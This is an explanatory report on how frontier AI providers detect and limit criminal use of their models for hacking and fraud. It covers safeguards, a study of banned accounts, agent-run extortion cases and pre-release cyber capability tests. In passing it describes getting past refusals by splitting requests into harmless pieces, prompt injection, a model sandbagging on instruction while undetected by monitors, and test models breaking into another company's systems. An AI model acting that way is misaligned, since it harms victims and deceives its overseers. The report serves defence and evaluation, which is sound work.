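# Deploying Frontier AI Models Safely Against Cybercrime and Fraud

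## What providers are protecting against, and the means they have

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can translate, write software, draft letters and answer questions about tax law, whereas older AI systems each did one job. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a current example. The provider is the company that trains such a model and offers it to users, directly or through cloud partners. Most of its customers are ordinary people and businesses, but a few are thieves.

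An agent is a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, with little human direction. It can open files, run programs and visit websites, and it uses the results to choose its next step. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that an agent may hand parts of a job to other agents. An agent can do much of the work that a criminal would still have to do after getting advice from a model.

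### How people reach a model

What a provider can do about a criminal depends first on how that person reaches the model.

| Route | What the provider sees | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product (the provider's own website or app) | The account, the prompts and the answers | The model's training, live checks, the account |
| Programming interface (a customer's software sends requests) | The customer's account and traffic, but often not the people behind it | The same, within the limits of the contract |
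| Cloud partner (another company hosts the model) | Often neither prompts nor answers | The model's training and the terms of supply; the partner polices accounts |
| Reseller (a third party sells on its access) | The reseller's account | Training and live checks; a ban hits the reseller and may miss the user |
| Download (the user runs the model's files) | Nothing | Only what it built in before release, which users can strip out |

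Investigators can easily review consumer chats because Anthropic keeps what people type into its Claude apps and what the model answers.

Providers find it harder to tell who is using a model through the application programming interface (API). A firm that builds a help desk on a model sends all its customers' questions through one account, so the provider may be serving thousands of people it cannot tell apart. Some business customers also had zero data retention, under which the provider answers a request and stores nothing. This suits a bank's legal department, but it makes it hard to spot a criminal who spreads misuse over several weeks and accounts, because no single request shows the pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for the 30-day retention the company introduced with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Many firms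 in regulated industries found the models difficult to use under this policy. In September, Anthropic announced an alternative in which customers keep the records in their own cloud storage and Anthropic's systems can still check them for misuse. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

Cloud partners such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) host other companies' models for their own customers. On its Amazon Bedrock service, AWS copies each model into accounts that the model's maker cannot enter, so the maker sees neither logs nor prompts. Fable 5 was briefly an exception. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers at launch had to let prompts and answers go to Anthropic for storage and human review, which one German practitioner called a "deal breaker". According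 to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS now keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic itself for up to 30 days, its staff may review what an automated check has flagged, and Anthropic receives none of the traffic. For customers eligible for the new storage scheme, AWS retains nothing until the end of December 2026. AWS keeps only flagged traffic for nearly all OpenAI models, and its *Data retention* states that it keeps nothing for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

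Amazon is therefore the only company that might see what a criminal does on Bedrock. If the criminal splits the work between Bedrock and Anthropic's own interface, each company can see at most part of it.

Resellers deliberately hide who is using a model. The reseller holds the account, forwards its buyers' requests and returns the answers, so the provider sees one customer where there may be hundreds. This is an established trade. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network that illegally sells buyers in China access to the top American models. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). Many of those buyers may only want a good coding assistant, but a fraudster who buys the same way is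 just as hidden from the provider.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them outside the developer's control. The developer cannot recall the copies, and Bengio and colleagues note that users can retrain the model to undo its safety training or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) contrasts this with hosted models, where the developer can monitor use, enforce its policies and revoke access. It also warns against relying too much on hosting, since closed models can leak or other developers can replicate them.

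### Intrusions and scams

Cybercrime, in the narrow sense, is crime against computer systems and the data in them, such as break-ins, theft, destruction and ransom demands. Fraud is deception for gain, usually money. Legal definitions differ from country to country. In practice the two overlap, most obviously in phishing, which uses deceptive messages or websites to get people to reveal passwords and other sensitive data. Criminals can use a stolen password to break into a company's network or empty a bank account.

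Intrusions tend to follow a similar series of steps, which security researchers call the cyberattack chain. In an attack on a haulage firm, for example, the attackers first collect information about the firm and its systems and look for weak points. (Some attackers instead search for a known weakness and then find out whose systems have it.) They then get in through a software flaw or with a password that an employee has given away. The first machine they reach is rarely the one they want, so they extend their access and try to make sure they can come back. Next they take data, such as contracts, payroll files or customer records. Finally, they extort the firm. They may lock its files with ransomware, malicious software that makes files inaccessible until the victim pays, or they may threaten to publish what they stole. Good backups help the firm recover locked files but don't stop the attackers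 from publishing stolen data.

Attacks are hardest for a provider to recognize at the beginning. Companies hire penetration testers to simulate attacks, with the owner's permission, so that the owner can fix the weaknesses they find. Their early requests to a model can look just like a criminal's, because the provider can't confirm from the text that the owner has given permission. A ransom demand addressed to a named company has far fewer innocent explanations, but by then the attacker already has the data.

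Fraudsters can run a scam without breaking into any system. They first find a victim, such as a lonely person on a dating site or a clerk in an accounts department. They then win the victim's trust, sometimes in minutes by posing as the victim's bank, sometimes over weeks of friendly conversation. Next they ask for money, or for the details that give access to it, and if the first payment goes through they often ask again. AI helps most directly with winning trust. Fraudsters have used cloned voices and deepfakes, AI-made recordings of people saying or doing things they never did, to pose as executives and relatives. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

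It is hard to say how much of this goes on. The same paper found little systematic data on AI-enabled fraud, in part because embarrassed victims do not report it. A provider may see the messages a fraudster drafts, but it does not see the payment, which happens elsewhere.

### Misuse, accidents and models acting on their own

Misuse is a person's use of a model to cause harm, as distinct from harm the model causes on its own. Suppose a company's customer database is deleted. If an extortionist directed an agent to delete it, that is misuse. If the company's own agent was told to clear out old files and deleted the wrong ones, that is an accident. If an agent deleted the records to escape human oversight, and nobody wanted it to, the harm came from the model's own conduct. Bengio and colleagues classify accidents and loss of control as malfunctions, and put systemic risks, such as labour market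 disruption, in a separate category.

A company suffers the same loss whether an extortionist or a clumsy AI agent causes it, but the remedies have little in common. To stop an extortionist, the provider needs to recognise what the person is trying to do and cut off their access. If an agent causes the loss by mistake, it needs better engineering, and closing the customer's account would make no sense.

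Some cases, such as prompt injection, are hard to classify. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that someone else's agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. This is misuse because a criminal is behind it, but the criminal does the damage through the victim's account.

### Uplift and dual use

Uplift is how much more harm someone can do with a model than without it, in speed, scale or depth. The same comparison works for harmless tasks. Suppose a tenant who speaks no German wants to write to a landlord in Berlin. The tenant could spend an evening with a dictionary and produce a letter that reads badly. With a model, the tenant could write a better letter in a minute, write to fifty landlords as easily as one, and perhaps raise a point of tenancy law they had never heard of. That difference is the uplift. If a free translation website would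 have done nearly as well, the uplift is small, however good the model's letter is.

Researchers measure how much a model helps people by running uplift studies, which give some participants a model and others only, say, the ordinary internet, and compare how they do. Real crimes have no such control group, so a gang's use of a model does not show that the gang needed it. Using evidence up to late 2025, Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether AI had raised the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. An increase in recorded attacks might also be due to better detection.

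Knowledge or work is dual-use if it helps both defenders and attackers. For example, a list of the windows that don't latch in a block of flats would be useful to both the caretaker and a burglar. Similarly, a model that finds software flaws quickly helps both owners who want to repair them and intruders who want to exploit them. A provider that blocks all such work therefore also takes a useful tool away from many defenders.

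### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, rarer or easier to stop. Providers start by testing a model's capabilities before release. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described a two-stage procedure typical of its members. Staff first measure whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, which is a preset level of dangerous ability at which the provider promises stronger safeguards. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum had weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and runaway AI in mind, but tests can also reveal less severe problems. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how testers found, before launch, that a tool for operating a computer could help people produce and distribute spam. The company built new detection for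 this misuse and an option to disable the tool for suspect accounts.

The provider then has to decide whether to release the model, by which routes, and to whom. It can start with a small group of users and widen it, or set up trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. For instance, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only to approved partners. A provider can correct most of these choices later, but it can't undo publishing the model's files.

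Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests. Developers show it examples of good refusals, then reward the answers preferred by human judges or by other models working from written principles. Much of this happens before release, alongside the tests, but it is only useful once people start using the model. It changes how the model behaves without removing the underlying ability, so people can sometimes get round it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps. According to the Frontier Model Forum, retraining the model on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo it. Too much refusal training also makes the model decline ordinary medical questions.

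*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the research organisation GovAI, lists filtering training data among current practices for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. This is harder to apply to hacking, where the same knowledge serves attack and defence. A model that knew nothing about how systems fail would be little help in protecting them.

Once a model is in service, providers monitor requests and answers as they happen. They mainly use classifiers, separate models that check whether a request or answer breaks a policy. They can also use probes, small classifiers that need less computation and read a model's internal activations (the intermediate results of its calculations) while it runs. When Anthropic's classifiers detect a likely attempt to obtain malicious software, the system can give the model extra instructions to steer its answer,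 or stop the answer entirely. Monitors also flag some harmless requests by mistake. If a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless requests and receives ten million of them a day, it produces ten thousand wrong flags daily.

Account enforcement deals with customers rather than individual messages. Staff look at a customer's pattern of violations and may warn the customer, close the account, or block attempts to open new ones under false names. Because each exchange may look harmless by itself, Anthropic uses software to summarize many exchanges, then examines the summaries for signs of what an account is doing. Its investigators also do threat intelligence, which means finding out who is behind malicious activity and how they operate. This includes monitoring forums where hackers talk.

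Incident response begins when these safeguards have failed and the harm is under way or done. The provider has to stop the activity, work out how it got through and fix the gap. In severe cases, it also reports the activity to the police. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends clear channels for outside security researchers to report what they find, because the provider may not be the first to notice. The provider should use what it learns in the next round of tests and training.

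No safeguard is enough on its own, because each has a known weakness: tests miss abilities, a reworded request gets past training, harmless-looking fragments of a request get past a classifier, and a banned customer returns under another name. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford says of the available methods that "None are wholly reliable". Providers therefore use defence in depth, combining independent safeguards so that one catches what another misses. How independent the safeguards are depends a good deal on how the user gets access to the model. A reseller makes both monitoring and account enforcement harder, and the provider can do neither once a criminal has downloaded an open-weight model.

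## Establish how criminals use the models for hacking and extortion

A provider that wants to know how criminals use its models can start with the accounts it has already banned. It has records of what those users asked for and what the model did, which victims and police rarely see. Incident-response firms, which companies hire after a break-in, see the damage but may be unable to tell whether the attackers used AI. A provider needs evidence from both sources and an understanding of what each one lacks.

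### 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose them from a larger group banned for the same reason that year because they had enough detail to analyse. The sample is therefore not random, and it probably omits accounts banned after only a couple of vague questions.

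The researchers took a summary of each account's activity and matched the actions in it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 broader tactics, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. This gave them 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare. Guru and colleagues found that 560 accounts (67.3%) used it to write malicious software and 64.7% used it to disguise files or code. Far fewer used it once they were inside a victim's network. 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised machine to others.

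The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for how threatening the person appeared, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Risk analysts often multiply such components, but then a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero. Someone who had built working malware but had no known victim yet would score zero, even though the provider would want to catch that person early. Adding the components produces a score that ranks cases by how much they should worry the provider, but its drawback is that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

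High-scoring accounts stood out mainly for hands-on work in networks they had already broken into. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique distinguished high-risk accounts as clearly. The signs that investigators usually rely on were weak indicators of risk. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 1 is a perfect match, and the number of techniques correlated no more strongly. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Risk did not depend on whether someone used the chat product, the programming interface or Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic coding tool, which 80% of the group used.

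Some of this may be because the score counts the model's contribution, so an account that has Claude operate inside a victim's network will tend to score high. The result is still useful for deciding whom to investigate first, because a provider that focuses only on users who look like experts will miss beginners who are already inside somebody's network.

The highest score, 100, went to a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic had reported in November 2025. The campaign used 30 ATT&CK techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because the attackers had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human input. ATT&CK has no entry for this, so a provider that codes its own cases should also record whether a person or the model chose each step, how many steps the model took between human instructions,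 and how many victims it worked on at once.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that criminals are moving towards more dangerous uses, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The techniques changed much less. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a compromised network rose 8.9%, phishing fell 8.6%, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16. If many accounts were close to the threshold for medium risk, a small rise in scores would move many of them above it. The upward trend seems believable, but the jump from 33% to 56% probably overstates its size.

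### Extortion in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes one criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude searched for vulnerable systems, worked inside the networks and sorted through the stolen records. It then used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data rather than locking the victims' files. Most demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, but the case study gives no figure for what anyone paid.

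Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described much less serious misuse. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive abilities. Attackers used AI for work they already did, such as correcting phishing emails or debugging malware. One Chinese-language group mainly sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows". The models refused openly malicious requests, so these users asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and presumably put them together elsewhere.

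The two accounts don't really conflict. In the hacking cases OpenAI described, people took text and code from a chat, whereas the extortionist had Claude run commands on victims' machines. Letting one person do the work of a team is a much larger gain than the modest one of saving a competent malware author an hour, even if none of the steps is new.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains the clearest examples of the larger gain. It covers several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and demanding money not to publish it. Most of their intrusions began with stolen or exposed login credentials. In one case, they used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

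Another affiliate broke into a company that supplies software over the internet and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens (stored credentials that keep a user logged in) from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. In a separate break-in at a software supplier, an attacker took data from thousands of customer organisations.

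The affiliates also stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. They reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. They claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but the only source for this is the criminals themselves.

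The criminal in the 2025 case attacked 17 organisations, while the thousands of victims in 2026 were customers of one supplier. A break-in at a shared supplier can reach thousands of organisations without AI, as the SolarWinds attack did in 2020, so the higher figure does not show that AI made extortionists a hundred times more productive. A provider should count the organisations attackers broke into separately from the organisations whose data they found there.

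More people work this way now than in 2025. Anthropic's investigators write that the methods of the November 2025 espionage campaign have spread to every class of attacker they looked at, partly because anyone can now download ready-made software for running such AI agents. In most of the hacking operations they describe, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned them into money. In several of the most serious break-ins, however, a person directed every step, so providers shouldn't treat the degree of automation as a measure of harm.

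OpenAI's point about novelty has held up fairly well. None of the operations in the September report depended on an entirely new kind of attack, and attackers still relied mostly on stolen credentials, unpatched systems and phishing. But some attackers found previously unknown software flaws with Claude's help. One, a lone hacktivist (someone who hacks for political ends), used such a flaw to get into at least four websites. All the hacking cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, none of them its most capable, so criminals did not need the best model available to carry out these attacks.

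### Black October

In October 2026, incident-response firms began to report far more work than usual, and people in the industry called the month "Black October". Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms about it. The results reported in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) vary widely between firms.

| Firm | What it counted | Change reported |
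|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Three times as many |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up about two-thirds |
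| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025; severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents | Flat on October 2025; billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | Flat on October 2025 |

SentinelOne had its busiest month ever. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance the same day.

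The largest increases in the table are mostly in requests for help, which are not the same as breaches. A company that Sygnia turns away will presumably call another firm, so several firms may count the same break-in. Some callers had not been attacked but wanted to know whether they were exposed to two old flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers using AI had disclosed the flaws that month. Samantha Lewis of the security firm Armadin told Axios that her team had spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits for such flaws, many of which did not work (Sabin, 2026, *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*).

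Sabin also offers a more ordinary explanation for part of the surge: ransomware gangs were returning from their usual summer lull. This could account for some of Cisco's increase, because Cisco compared October with the rest of 2026. It can't explain Kroll's or Rapid7's increases, because they compared October with the previous October.

Nobody has a figure for how much of the rise was due to AI. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the firms blame AI for making weaknesses easier to find. *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) concludes that the same firms' accounts did not establish AI as the cause. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, was also wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders, because severe cases had not increased.

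The label covers unrelated things. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, uses it for hackers who used AI tools, PHP flaws that researchers found, AI agents that took unauthorised actions, and human error. Only the hackers are a case of misuse, although criminals soon exploited the PHP flaws too. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaws as under attack five days after saying it had seen no exploitation.

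Governments have tied a small number of attacks to AI. EconoTimes reports that Switzerland had confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of them successful. Kobie writes that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions in November, and that the Canadian government reported AI attacks on its digital infrastructure. These statements are better evidence than a firm's general impression, but they don't include which model was involved or what it did. A provider could ask investigators for the times and network addresses of a confirmed attack and search its own records for a match. It would learn more about AI's part in Black October from a few dozen matched cases than from another survey of workloads.

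### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

Counts of software flaws do not directly measure the threat, because attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them, a share that has held steady. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws for the year by 13 November 2026, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

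If the number of recorded flaws doubles and attackers still exploit the same percentage, the number they exploit doubles too. At 1.4%, 48,150 recorded flaws would mean about 670 exploited ones, and 100,222 would mean about 1,400.

The real increase is probably smaller, because the share of recorded flaws known to be exploited was higher in 2025. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of known exploited ones in 2025, or about 1.8% of the flaws recorded. Going from 884 to 1,400 would be a rise of nearly 60%. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026) also shows the share falling, from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later.

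The figure of 1,400 exploited flaws is itself an estimate. The firm counted 495 in the first half of 2026. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, calculates that this was 10% more than in the previous six months, while recorded flaws rose by 45%. To reach 1,400 by mid-November, attackers would have had to start exploiting about 900 more in four and a half months, which would be a sharp acceleration. Garrity's figures end too early to show whether it happened.

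Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google's threat-intelligence group found a faster rise, with exploitation growing by almost 100%. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI has measurably changed the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Google and VulnCheck keep separate records, so one figure can't be used to correct the other. A provider planning for next year should allow for anything between a modest rise and a doubling.

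Flaws found with AI do not seem to attract criminals more than other flaws do. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. That number may well grow, since exploitation can take months or years to come to light. Counts of exploited flaws also miss a good deal of crime, including most of the ShinyHunters affiliates' break-ins, which relied on credentials instead.

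### What providers can't see

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report aren't typical misuse and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. They are good evidence of what criminals can do with a model, but not of how often they do it. A provider can partly fix this for itself by taking a random sample of all the accounts it bans for hacking and coding them the same way as the published cases. It should also recode some older cases whenever its detection improves, or it will mistake better detection for worsening crime.

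Random sampling doesn't account for criminals the provider never caught. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which may well be because of their stronger safeguards, as the company suggests. But its records would look the same if some attackers had evaded both the safeguards and the investigators.

Criminals also use more than one company's models. The Chinese-language group that OpenAI banned used ChatGPT for phishing and malware while looking into what it could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead, or verify anything else that happened outside its own service. When a model gives someone code, the provider often doesn't know whether that person used it. An agent leaves a fuller record because the provider can see the commands it ran and the results. This is one reason Anthropic's recent cases are much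 more detailed than OpenAI's older ones. Some of the apparent growth in what criminals do with AI may therefore come from providers seeing more of it.

The hardest problem in estimating uplift is still the lack of a control group, since the ShinyHunters affiliates might have broken into the same supplier anyway. The nearest substitute would be a comparison with similar break-ins by gangs that didn't use AI, using timings from incident-response firms. Providers don't yet publish such comparisons, so their estimates rest largely on investigators' judgement of how long the work would have taken without AI.

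### Uplift in speed, scale and depth

The evidence of uplift is strongest for the scale of attacks. One person extorted 17 organisations in a month. The lone hacktivist in the September report targeted 42 and breached at least 14. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, using one method with small adjustments for each. One person probably could not have done any of this by hand at that pace. Human capacity is still a limit, however. Sygnia's chief executive described an American company that tried to pay its ransom, but the gang replied that it was too busy and would be back when it had capacity.

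It is harder to judge how much AI speeds up attacks. Three hours to take over a company's cloud systems is fast, but without a comparison nobody can say how much time AI saved. Wider figures are consistent with attackers getting faster. Garrity found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication barely moved, at roughly 200, so attackers were not rushing to exploit every new flaw.

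The evidence is mixed on depth, meaning how far attackers get into a system and how much damage they do. Guru and colleagues found beginners increasingly using Claude inside networks to do work that once took expertise. If that were already making attacks worse in general, incident-response firms should be seeing more severe cases, but Rapid7 saw 41% more incidents in October and no increase in severe ones. This is only one firm in one month, but it suggests that the extra attacks so far have mostly been less severe.

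## Measure dangerous cyber capability before release

A provider can learn from banned accounts what criminals have done with models that are already public. To find out what criminals could do with its next model, the provider has to test it before release. These tests measure what the model can do without safeguards. Providers test separately whether the safeguards work.

### From a feared harm to a decision

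A provider starts by writing down the harm it wants to prevent and how a model could contribute to it. It chooses tests that serve as proxies for that harm and runs them in a way that draws out the model's full ability. It then compares the results with a capability threshold and decides which safeguards the model needs. It has to set the threshold before seeing the scores, because a company close to a launch date will be tempted to set it just above the model's scores.

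Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that cybersecurity met all five conditions, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI that speeds up AI research.

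OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it brings in human experts or outside evaluators. A panel of senior staff then weighs all the evidence, without being bound by the scores, and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

Much of the difficulty in measuring cyber capability is drawing out the model's full ability. Testers use a version that rarely refuses, run it on its highest settings, and give it the best available software for running tools and keeping track of a long job. This software can matter as much as the model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos broke all the way into the consultancy's test network, until a cheap piece of extra software closed the gap between the models. Because attackers will keep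 improving such software after release, OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, did so when testers told it to, and the company's monitors didn't notice. This makes a low score harder to trust, though it isn't evidence that Astra underperforms unprompted.

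### Puzzles, simulated networks and people

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. They are quick to repeat, so they are good for comparing models over time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has used them for years. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

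Puzzles test one skill at a time, but an intruder has to link dozens of steps. Models may also have seen the answers in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI suspected the answers had leaked into the training data, so it made a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026.

Cyber ranges are simulated company networks that a model must work through by itself. They show whether it can plan, recover from mistakes and apply what it learns on one machine to the next. But each range is only one network, and ranges usually lack things that make real attacks difficult, such as defenders who notice an alarm and respond.

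Neither puzzles nor ranges directly measure uplift. An uplift study of people attempting an attack would more closely resemble the crimes Anthropic describes, in which people and agents share the work. But it would be slow and expensive, and the volunteers would not be criminals. In a small study, researchers could easily mistake differences in the participants' skill for an effect of the model. A large study might not finish before the provider released a newer model.

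OpenAI's thresholds for hacking don't require a study with novices. Its lower threshold for biological weapons depends on how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021, but its cyber thresholds mostly describe what the model can do by itself, which a cyber range or an expert-led test can show. A model can therefore fall below both cyber thresholds and still greatly help a small-time extortionist.

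### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft, add safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company, and add safeguards against the model's misconduct before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026.

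There are also two ways for a model to reach Critical. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and build working attacks on them, with no human involved. Or it can devise a novel attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Critical safeguards apply during development as well as at release. The framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified them when it published this version in April 2025, and expected to revise the document before any model reached Critical.

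"Many", "hardened" and "novel" are open to interpretation, so two honest reviewers could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model is Critical.

### How OpenAI came to rate Astra as Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. Without waiting for proof of the capability, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first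 public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

It is less clear how much of the delay was due to the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI says it slowed down because of the evidence about Astra and because its models had broken into another company's systems during testing in July. The two-week pause came straight after that incident. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work throughout, so this was a partial pause rather than the halt its framework describes, though it had not yet concluded that Astra was over the threshold.

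It did so on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra far outperformed the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the rebuilt ExploitBench, where it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and separately went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

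One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and outside results were mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard, but neither model solved an Elite one. (Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the difficulty labels are probably rough or the sets small.) On this evidence, Astra was much better than its predecessor but some way from being able to break into anything. OpenAI was still right to choose the higher rating, because an unnecessary Critical rating causes delay and inconvenience, while an unwarranted High rating could give criminals the ability. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later and limited the most advanced cyber work to a small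 group of testers.

### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

The best outside check on that rating came on 1 December, when the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) uses The Last Ones as its comparison, which Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete, in April.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
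|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, with expert review of its design |
| Way in | Planted by the designers | None planted |
| Human defenders | None | None |
| Models that finished | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Models that never finished | All others tested at the time | GPT-5.6 Sol |

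Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research areas. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrator control of the research area. The Institute gave them only this goal. They ran experiments to test their hypotheses about the systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The Institute had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

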